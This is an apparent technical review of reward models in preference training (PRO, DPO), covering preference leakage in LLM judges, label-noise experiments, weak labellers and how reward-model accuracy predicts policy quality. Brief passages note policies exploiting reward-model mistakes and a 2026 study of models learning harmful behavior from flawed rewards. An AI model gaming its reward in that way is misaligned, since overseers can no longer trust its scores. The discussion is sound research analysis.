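In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a judge overrates a policy because the judge is related to the model that produced the policy's training data. Preference leakage differs from a judge's preference for its own writing because the judge is evaluating another model's answers.

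To measure it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the students against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

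$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right), \qquad \bar{W}_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar{W}_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A 14-billion-parameter student gave similar results. Leakage is therefore common but doesn't affect every pair of judges. Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the judges and the training data, using Mistral-7B and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

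| What connected the judge to the training | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers, for DPO training | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

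The DPO result is the closest to the PRO experiment, where GPT-4 wrote none of the candidate answers and could influence the policy only through the reward model's preferences. In an otherwise even match, a score of 5.2% means that the related judge gives its student a win rate of about 52.6% and the other judge gives it about 47.4%. An effect of this size could change which of two nearly equal policies wins, but it could not explain a lopsided win. Without win rates for the two PRO policies, readers can't easily tell how much of the margin might be due to leakage.

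Li and colleagues did not test whether a judge's preferences can pass through a reward model to the policy. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that they can. A reward model trained on data without any list answers preferred lists 51% of the time, close to chance. When pairs favoring lists made up 0.7% of the training data, the figure rose to 77.5%. They then used reward models with such biases to choose pairs for DPO, and the resulting policies used more of the favored formatting. Starling-34B could have passed on GPT-4's preferences for tone or length in the same way.

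The judges' preference for related students does not seem to come from recognizing their answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did have distinctive features. When another language model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

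Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4, such as Alpaca or Vicuna. The share of the student's losses that GPT-4 wrongly called wins was 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of the student's wins that it wrongly called losses. Changing the prompt to counter this bias did not help, but calibration using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

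Starling-34B's advantage in PRO may still reflect more than GPT-4's preferences. Its scores agree with most human votes in Chatbot Arena, and Zhu and colleagues report that it scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in 78% of pairs from another safety dataset. A policy trained with such a reward model could well be better by human standards too. But GPT-4 is a poor judge for testing this, because it would probably favor that policy even if people did not.

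### Using a second reward model as the judge

A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. It also takes little enough compute to run on every test prompt. Song and colleagues computed reward scores on four test sets with 8,552 prompts in total, about a hundred times as many as they seem to have used for their GPT-4 and human comparisons.

A policy trained and evaluated with the same reward model can score highly by exploiting that model's mistakes. Song and colleagues therefore used one reward model for training and another for evaluation. Their 2024 paper on data diversity identifies the two as OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. Both come from the same developers and the same family of base models, and they probably share some training data. If both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy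 that learned to give such answers in training will also score too highly in evaluation.

They also had GPT-4 compare LLaMA-7B policies trained with two, three or four answers per prompt, showing it each pair of outputs in both orders. GPT-4's preferences agreed with the reward scores in every comparison, which makes it less likely that the result came from mistakes the two reward models share. But all these policies had learned from the same training reward model. When policies trained with two different reward models are compared, an evaluator related to only one of those models might favor the policy trained with it. For example, OpenAssistant's larger model might favor a policy trained with Pythia-1.4B, and Starling-7B might favor one trained with Starling-34B.

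Liu and colleagues tested two possible evaluators, GPT-J and Starling-34B, against human scores. Three postgraduates graded an Alpaca-7B policy's answers on qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and accuracy. The researchers split each test set into five parts and plotted the average human score for each part against the average reward score. GPT-J's averages had little relation to the human ones, but Starling-34B's were reasonably consistent with them, so the researchers used Starling-34B to evaluate their PPO and DPO policies.

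These plots only weakly support that use. Averaging across a fifth of a test set hides disagreements about individual answers, and Liu and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. The plots also compare groups of prompts, and some prompts are easier to answer well, so an evaluator could recognize the easier groups and still misjudge which of two policies is better.

The PPO results are more convincing on this point. On the mixed test set, Starling-34B ranked the four policies in the same order as people did, except for two that people gave equal win rates. This is direct evidence that Starling-34B can separate better policies from worse ones as people judge them, although there were only four policies and the differences between most of them were large.

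But it can't independently judge a policy that it helped to train, and GPT-4 is only partly independent of it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used a more careful arrangement to study how models learn harmful behavior from flawed rewards. They trained with rewards from a Llama model, evaluated the results with an OpenAI model, and checked the OpenAI model's scores against those of three human annotators.

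## What wrong rankings and better candidates do to the trained model

A more accurate reward model puts fewer pairs in the wrong order, and a short calculation gives an estimate of how much this should help training. The estimate assumes that errors are spread randomly across pairs, which isn't true of real reward models. Better candidate answers can also improve a policy a great deal, even if the reward model stays the same.

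### How much of the training signal random errors remove

Suppose a reward model orders a share $p$ of the pairs correctly and reverses the rest at random. Take PRO's ranking loss for two candidates, without temperatures, at the start of training, when the policy scores both answers about equally. Each correct pair pushes the policy towards the better answer with a strength of 1/2. Each reversed pair pushes it just as hard towards the worse one. The average push towards the better answer is

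$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2p - 1)$$

A perfect ranking gives an average push of 1/2, and random errors multiply this by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a ranking is correct. At $p = 0.5$ the pushes cancel. On the cleaned harmlessness test, Pythia-1.4B was right 53.56% of the time and Starling-34B 77.34%, which gives factors of 0.07 and 0.55. By this estimate, a policy trained with Starling-34B gets a push nearly eight times as strong as one trained with Pythia-1.4B.

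The estimate holds only early in training. As the policy learns to favor better answers, reversed pairs push harder against this preference and correct pairs push less for it. If the policy learns a general pattern instead of memorizing individual pairs, the two forces balance when its score for the better answer exceeds its score for the worse one by $\log(p/(1-p))$. This gap is 0.14 for the less accurate reward model and 1.23 for the more accurate one.

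Random errors also average out in a large dataset. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, this version needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is the same $2p-1$, since $\varepsilon = 1-p$. At the two models' accuracies on the mixed test set, the 72,652 training pairs in CHH-RLHF would be equivalent to about 2,600 clean pairs if Pythia-1.4B (59.4%) labeled them and 26,500 if Starling-34B (80.2%) did.

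A tenfold difference in useful data may not change the policy much. Song and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PRO on two answers per prompt, using either 3,000 or 24,000 prompts. The eightfold increase raised the reward from 50.13 to 53.78 for OPT-1.3B and from 53.31 to 55.16 for LLaMA-7B. If random errors only shrank the useful dataset, a large gap in ranking accuracy might change the reward by only a few points.

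### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, controlled the share of wrong labels directly. They used DPO to train T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and to answer helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's data. The starting policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four random pairs. They treated the scores of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth, and used these "gold" scores to decide which labels were correct and to measure how often the trained policy beat the starting one.

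They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels by flipping them at random, by flipping them more often when the two gold scores were close, or by adding a random error to each score and relabelling the pairs. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different random seeds.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A policy trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting policy more than half the time, but training with 50% wrong labels made the policy worse.

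Every 10 points of label errors lower the factor $2p-1$ by the same 0.2, so the win rate is much less sensitive to this factor when labels are mostly right. Gao and colleagues saw steep losses at error rates like Pythia-1.4B's 46% on the harmlessness test, and small losses at rates like Starling-34B's 23%. If PRO behaves similarly, switching from Pythia-1.4B to Starling-34B could bring a large improvement, while raising accuracy from 80% to 90% would help much less. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 supplied the labels for the accuracy test, whereas the gold reward model defined the correct labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

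Chowdhury and colleagues also tested their method with known label errors. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with clearly different scores and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels, so $2p-1$ was 0.2. DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after 1,000 steps with flipped labels, having dipped to 0.72 at step 400. PPO fell further, from 0.99 to 0.78. On this easy task, losing four-fifths of the first-order signal therefore lowered DPO's final reward by about a tenth.

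Their corrected loss brought the reward back to 0.99:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the labels as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. However, a developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$, and the correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be wrong. The researchers also derived a version for longer rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which is the basis of PRO's loss, so a developer could try the same correction in PRO.

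Other remedies have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model generally did not help. Discarding pairs with close gold scores helped, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are just as common among pairs with very different scores. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires a flipped pair to lose its influence on the trained model as the implicit reward of one of its answers grows without limit. The paper proves that Dr. DPO, an earlier variant designed for noisy data, does not meet this standard.

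### Errors on pairs that are nearly equal

A reward model is most likely to misrank two answers of similar quality, and these errors should do less harm than random flips. The two kinds of error can be compared by the average quality gap between the answers labelled better and worse, as a share of the gap under a perfect ranking. If a fraction $p$ of pairs are labelled correctly, random flips give a share of $2p-1$. The share is $\sin(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2}))$ if answer quality is normally distributed and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error.

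| Accuracy | Share kept with random flips | Share kept with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 53.56% (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 77.34% (Starling-34B) | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Both reward models keep more of the difference when their errors come from noisy scores, but Starling-34B still keeps nearly seven times as much as Pythia-1.4B. The $2p-1$ estimate is therefore too low for each reward model when errors are clustered, but the comparison between the two changes little.

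In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) studied a real labeller. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, on part of HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. Its labels matched the human labels on 60.6% of the pairs. A separate gold reward model scored OPT-125M's preferred answer 2.27 points higher than the other answer on average when the labels matched, and only 0.36 points lower when they didn't. Over all pairs, OPT-125M's labels kept 81% of the average quality difference found with the human labels, while random flips at the same rate would have kept 21%.

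Tao and Li then used DPO to train OPT-1.3B on different sets of labels and scored the results with the gold reward model. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored about 2.2.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it agreed | 100% | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it disagreed | 0% | 4.01 |
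| Random flips, all pairs | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Random flips, only unflipped pairs | 100% | 4.57 |
| Random flips, only flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

OPT-125M's labels and the randomly flipped labels agreed with people equally often, but training on OPT-125M's labels gave a reward 0.93 points higher. This lead is suggestive, because two single runs could differ by 0.5 points by chance: over five random splits of the data, the rewards had variances of 0.12 for OPT-125M's labels and 0.14 for human labels. Training only on pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with people gave a reward of 4.01, compared with 1.53 for training only on randomly flipped pairs, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference.

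When OPT-125M disagreed with the human workers, the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time. In one case, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human worker chose a reply asking whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M chose one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. By the gold reward model's standard, OPT-125M's labels were therefore better than its rate of agreement with people suggests.

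This may explain why Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three types of noise, even though two of them mostly affected pairs of nearly equal responses. They used the same reward model to identify wrong labels and to judge the policies, so every wrong label was also wrong by the final standard. The types of noise also become similar at high error rates, when even clear-cut pairs are often mislabeled. At low error rates, none of them did much damage.

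Even the randomly flipped labels produced 70% as much improvement as human labels. One likely reason is that Tao and Li first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers, and even the worse answer in a pair can teach a base model to reply like an assistant. PRO's SFT loss probably offers similar protection against wrong rankings.

None of these experiments tests the most worrying type of error, a systematic bias such as a preference for long answers. More data would reinforce this kind of error instead of averaging it out. Two reward models with 75% accuracy could have very different effects if one makes scattered mistakes and the other keeps making the same one.

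### Small models as labellers

Tao and Li also compared labellers of different sizes. OPT-1.3B learned about equally well from the labels of OPT-125M, another copy of OPT-1.3B, and Llama-3-8B, and sometimes did better with OPT-125M's labels than with GPT-4's. GPT-4 worked only from a prompt, while the smaller labellers had trained on HH-RLHF. These results are evidence against the claim that a larger labeller must produce a better policy. They are weaker evidence about the effect of labeller accuracy, because the larger labellers may not have been much more accurate on this data.

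Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, developed this approach further with OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B as labellers. They trained each labeller on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and had it label the other 70%, which they used to train policies with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Their labellers are small reward models, since they output a score and learn from the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair's loss then gets a weight based on the score gap $D$ between the two answers:

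$$C = 2\,\sigma(D) - 1$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(D)$ is the probability $p$ that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The weight is therefore $2p-1$ again, but with $p$ calculated separately for each pair. A pair gets no weight if the labeller's scores give $p = 1/2$, and nearly full weight if they give $p$ close to 1.

The table gives the policies' "gold reward accuracy" on HH-RLHF, in percent, averaged over four policy sizes. The unweighted method follows Tao and Li's approach, and all the policies trained on the same pairs of answers.

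| Policies | Human labels | Small labeller, unweighted | Small labeller, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B to 13B | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | 67.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

The weighted method did best, but it differs from the unweighted one in its labeller as well as its weighting. The unweighted method's labeller, trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, matched human preferences on only about 52% of the HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 63 to 64% for the weighted method's labeller. The gain could come from better labels, the weighting, or both.

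Surprisingly, labels that agreed with human labels only 52% of the time did as well as the human ones. If the disagreements were random errors, $2p-1$ would be about 0.05, and the model could learn almost nothing from the labels. The labels may have been better than their agreement with people implies, or the measure may not be sensitive to label quality.

Gold reward accuracy is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scores the policy's answer higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. It measures how often preference training improved the answer, but not by how much, and it can't rank policies with different starting points. With human labels, OPT-1.3B reached 71.5% and OPT-13B only 56.9%, but the smaller model didn't necessarily give better answers. Afzali and colleagues point out that a stronger starting model has less room to improve.

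The same problem affects comparisons between label sources. Each policy began with supervised fine-tuning on the answers that its own labels preferred. If human labels produced a better starting point, further improvement would have been harder and the final figure could have been lower. An average gold reward for each policy, like the one Tao and Li report, would avoid this problem. Afzali and colleagues also ran each setting only once because of the cost.

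Their results still offer some support for using score gaps, as PRO's temperatures do, but in a different form. PRO multiplies the policy's scores by the raw gap, which has no upper limit. When Afzali and colleagues weighted a Qwen policy's training by the raw gap capped at 1, gold reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 69.2%, compared with 75.2% for $2\sigma(D)-1$. Someone could test a bounded weight like this in PRO. It would also limit the effect of a reward model with widely spread scores.

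### Better candidates with the same reward model

Changing the labels affects which of the available answers the policy learns to prefer, but changing the answers themselves can have a larger effect. In the original PRO experiments, Song and colleagues added a third answer to each HH-RLHF pair, from either Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT, and ranked the answers with the same reward model. The table gives the reward on their evaluation model for five ways of training LLaMA-7B.

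| Method | Pairs only | Plus an Alpaca answer | Plus a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| SFT on the top answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |

Replacing the Alpaca answer with a ChatGPT answer raised PRO's reward by 9.25 points. The PRO-trained model came within about half a point of ChatGPT, which scored 68.48. DPO, RRHF and SFT gained 5 to 8 points from the same change. Reinforcement learning gained only 1.4, perhaps because the model learns mostly from its own answers.

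Much of this gain could come from imitation, because the ChatGPT answer is the SFT target whenever the reward model ranks it first. The ranking still matters, since picking the top answer at random would have made ChatGPT's answer the target only a third of the time. But even a weak reward model can probably identify an answer that is much better than the others.

Candidate quality can't explain the difference between Liu and colleagues' two PRO policies if both runs used the same pairs of answers. It matters more for improving PRO in practice, since a developer with a weak reward model and mediocre candidates might gain more from replacing the candidates than from improving the reward model.

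### More answers or more prompts

Song and colleagues also extended the rankings to up to five answers. Longer rankings generally gave better results, but the benefit depended on which model wrote the added answers. One extra answer from Alpaca helped and further ones added little, while extra ChatGPT answers kept improving the policy.

Variety also seemed to help. With four answers per prompt, adding one from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie was the weaker model. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy learns what to avoid from varied bad answers. Alternatively, the reward model may make fewer mistakes when the answers differ more in quality. The weight of the SFT loss rises with ranking length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of answers.

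In 2024, Song and colleagues asked how to spend a fixed budget of labelled answers. Each column below uses 48,000 answers in total.

| Policy and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT on the top answer | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
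| LLaMA-7B, SFT on the top answer | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Using more answers and fewer prompts improved every row, by 1.5 to 2.4 points in total. With an eighth of the budget, four answers per prompt again beat two in every row. SFT uses only the top answer but gained about as much as PRO, so most of the benefit probably came from having a better top answer. The budget was hypothetical, because a reward model ranked all the answers. A developer who uses a reward model can score extra answers easily, but may find good prompts harder to collect.

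### How good the preferred answers need to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a theoretical reason for the importance of the best candidates. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be how often an answer $y$ appears among the preferred answers to a prompt, and $\pi_l(y)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If the two are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

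$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

DPO makes an answer more likely if it is more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Wrong labels mix the two groups and move the ratio between these two frequencies towards 1. If an answer is nine times as common among preferred answers when every label is right, the ratio falls to 2.6 when 77.34% of the labels are right and to 1.1 when 53.56% are right.

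The formula also shows a limit on what labels can do, because if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the trained policy just reproduces the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO gets no direct signal to raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data, although their proof ignores a real network's ability to generalize from similar answers.

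Their experiments support this emphasis on the preferred answers. Improving the rejected answers while keeping the preferred ones fixed made little difference, whereas improving the preferred answers consistently helped. Better preferred answers also helped when the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed the same.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are weak. Its method pairs an answer from a small model with one from a weaker model and labels the first as preferred, without using a reward model. When the preferred answers came from Qwen-2.5-3B, DPO on these pairs gave Tülu-3-8B an average score 0.4 points higher than training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much stronger models. Preferred answers from Llama-3.2-3B raised Tülu's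 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 5.5 points, although that model is worse at GSM8K than Tülu.

The two findings are compatible. In Pan and colleagues' formula, a $\beta$ below 1 amplifies the ratio, so the policy can move past the preferred answers in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones. Training that only imitates the top answer lacks this mechanism. PRO's contrast between answers may therefore give it an advantage over best-of-n fine-tuning when the policy is already better than the models that write the candidates.

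### Where a reward model can still help

The earlier bell-curve model gives a rough comparison between a better reward model and better candidates. The table shows how many standard deviations the selected answer's expected quality lies above the average candidate's, based on the two reward models' accuracies on the mixed test set.

| Reward model accuracy | Best of two candidates | Best of four candidates |
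|---|---|---|
| 59.4% (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 80.2% (Starling-34B) | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 1.03 |

Using the more accurate reward model to choose between two answers gives a larger gain than using the less accurate one to choose among four. Extra candidates also help more when the reward model is good. But taking candidates from a source whose average answer is one standard deviation better would bring a larger gain than any in the first two rows.

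A reward model can also find bad labels in existing data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five public DPO datasets with a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. In four of them, it gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of the pairs. They then built a dataset, UltraMix, mostly from good-quality prompts and only from pairs where the reward model agreed with the label. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 53.96 to 56.04 for a Llama model and from 59.56 to 62.05 for a Qwen model.

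These benchmarks include mathematics, coding and factual questions, so the gain doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences. But Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by reward alone was not enough. Their first version, filtered by reward, prompt quality and difficulty, improved the Llama model's average by only 0.2 points over TuluDPO and did worse on code and instruction-following. They had to add back examples of particular tasks to get the full improvement.

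A reward model helps least when the source of an answer already indicates its quality, as in delta learning. It helps most when the candidates come from the same model or similar ones, because their source then doesn't indicate which answer is better. Many HH-RLHF pairs are of this type, so PRO needs people or a reward model to rank them.

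## Other experiments that changed the reward model

Liu and colleagues' two PRO runs are too few to show why one reward model worked better than the other. Other researchers have kept the training method fixed and changed the reward model, sometimes comparing more than a dozen. They used DPO, reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection instead of PRO, so their results apply to PRO only where the same mechanism is at work. In the experiments most similar to PRO, a reward model scores a fixed set of answers before training begins.

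### Two reward models of the same size

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, had a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B write 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt. A reward model scored all the answers, and a pair entered the training data if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, $\tau$ is a constant and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the better answer has to score at least 1.73 points higher. DPO then trained the policy on the selected pairs.

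The researchers tried two reward models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters each. OpenAssistant had trained one on several preference datasets, including Anthropic's. The researchers trained the other only on WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between long answers to questions. Both reward models scored answers to the same 12,193 WebGPT prompts, and the researchers also used them for PPO and for best-of-n fine-tuning, which they call rejection sampling. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 300 AlpacaEval questions, and graded their MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

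| Method | Win rate, WebGPT-only reward model | Win rate, OpenAssistant reward model | Grade, WebGPT-only | Grade, OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 69.8% | 4.95 | 5.11 |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 68.2% | 71.0% | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 68.9% | 71.9% | 5.13 | 5.35 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 72.3% | 74.9% | 5.24 | 5.35 |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 72.9% | 67.6% | 5.31 | 5.20 |

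Khaki and colleagues conclude that PPO is more sensitive than RS-DPO to the quality of the reward model. This is plausible, since PPO uses the reward model to score new answers throughout training, but the figures hardly support it. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the difference between two has a standard error of nearly 4. With the OpenAssistant reward model, PPO's win rate rose by 4.7 points and RS-DPO's rose by 2.6 at the 0.85 threshold, a gap well within the noise. At the 0.80 threshold, RS-DPO's win rate fell by more than 5 points, a bigger change than PPO's.

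The evidence that the OpenAssistant reward model was better overall is a little stronger, because it came out ahead in eight of the ten comparisons. But some of its advantage may come from the larger gaps between its scores, which let more pairs pass the threshold. At 0.85, it selected 33,755 pairs, compared with 11,458 for the WebGPT-only reward model. When the two selected similar amounts of data, the results were mixed. The OpenAssistant reward model at 0.90 selected 12,611 pairs and produced a win rate of 71.9%, slightly below the 72.3% from the WebGPT-only model's 11,458 pairs, but its MT-Bench grade was still 0.11 higher.

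A wider score spread also affects training in PRO. It increases the weight on each pair through PRO's temperatures, whereas with a fixed threshold it increases the number of training pairs.

How much a reward model can help also depends on whether training uses the answers it scores low. On HH-RLHF prompts, best-of-n fine-tuning left Llama-2-7B's win rate unchanged at 60.2%, while DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers raised it to 72.5% with the same reward model. *TS-Align* (2024) reports a similar difference for Alpaca-7B, where DPO beat best-of-n fine-tuning by about 10 points with the same reward model's labels and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. PRO also learns from the lower-ranked answers, but this added little in Song and colleagues' experiments with four candidates.

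### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

The most informative experiment for PRO is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which examined which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of a policy trained with it. The researchers trained policies with nine reward models, and people judged the resulting policies. The researchers then turned the useful measurements into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

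Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers, and its scores were used to build a separate dataset. The top-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for every reward model. DPO then trained nine copies of the policy, one on each dataset. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from these policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which.

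The table gives each reward model's accuracy on a separate set of about 16,000 human votes, and the Arena score of the policy trained with it. Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on human votes | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 7 billion | 62.1% | 1204 |
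| OffsetBias-8B | 8 billion | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 8 billion | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (policy before DPO) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 27 billion | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 20 billion | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 340 billion | 59.3% | 1172 |

Whether training helped depended on the reward model. Four of the nine policies did no better than the model they started from. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual Arena scale means that people would prefer the best over the worst about 56% of the time. All nine reward models were popular and scored well on RewardBench, so including a weak one like Pythia-1.4B might have widened the range.

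Reward model size did not predict the results. The 340-billion-parameter model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version beat its 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points. Athene's larger version beat its smaller one, but by less than the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than their other measurements did, and they report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and those scores. Because they tested only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which come from some of the same researchers. The relationship is loose. For example, OffsetBias-8B was 3 points less accurate than Skywork-Llama-8B, but its policy scored 24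 points higher.

How well a reward model's score predicts the quality of the policy also depends on the test. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with slightly worse policies. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 chatbots by their average results, and how closely its ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. A reward model can get such averages right while misjudging many of the individual pairs that training uses. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

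These results should carry over to PRO fairly well if the training code sorts the candidates by reward score. In both Frick and colleagues' experiments and PRO, a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers once, and its ranking determines what the policy learns to imitate and avoid. Because Frick and colleagues used DPO, their results reflect only the order of the answers, while PRO's results would also depend on the gaps between their scores.

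Frick and colleagues also measured Starling-34B's accuracy, although they did not train a policy with it. It agreed with 62.9% of the human votes, third among the reward models they tested, after the two Athene models. But a rule that always favors the longer answer agreed with 59.8%. When people preferred the shorter answer, Starling-34B agreed with them only 39.2% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B and 62.7% for Nemotron. This is direct evidence that Starling-34B favors longer answers, a bias it might have passed on to Liu and colleagues' PRO policy.

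### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one, without any retraining. The reward model's accuracy predicts success well here. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most questions require picking the one correct answer out of four. The same reward models then chose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

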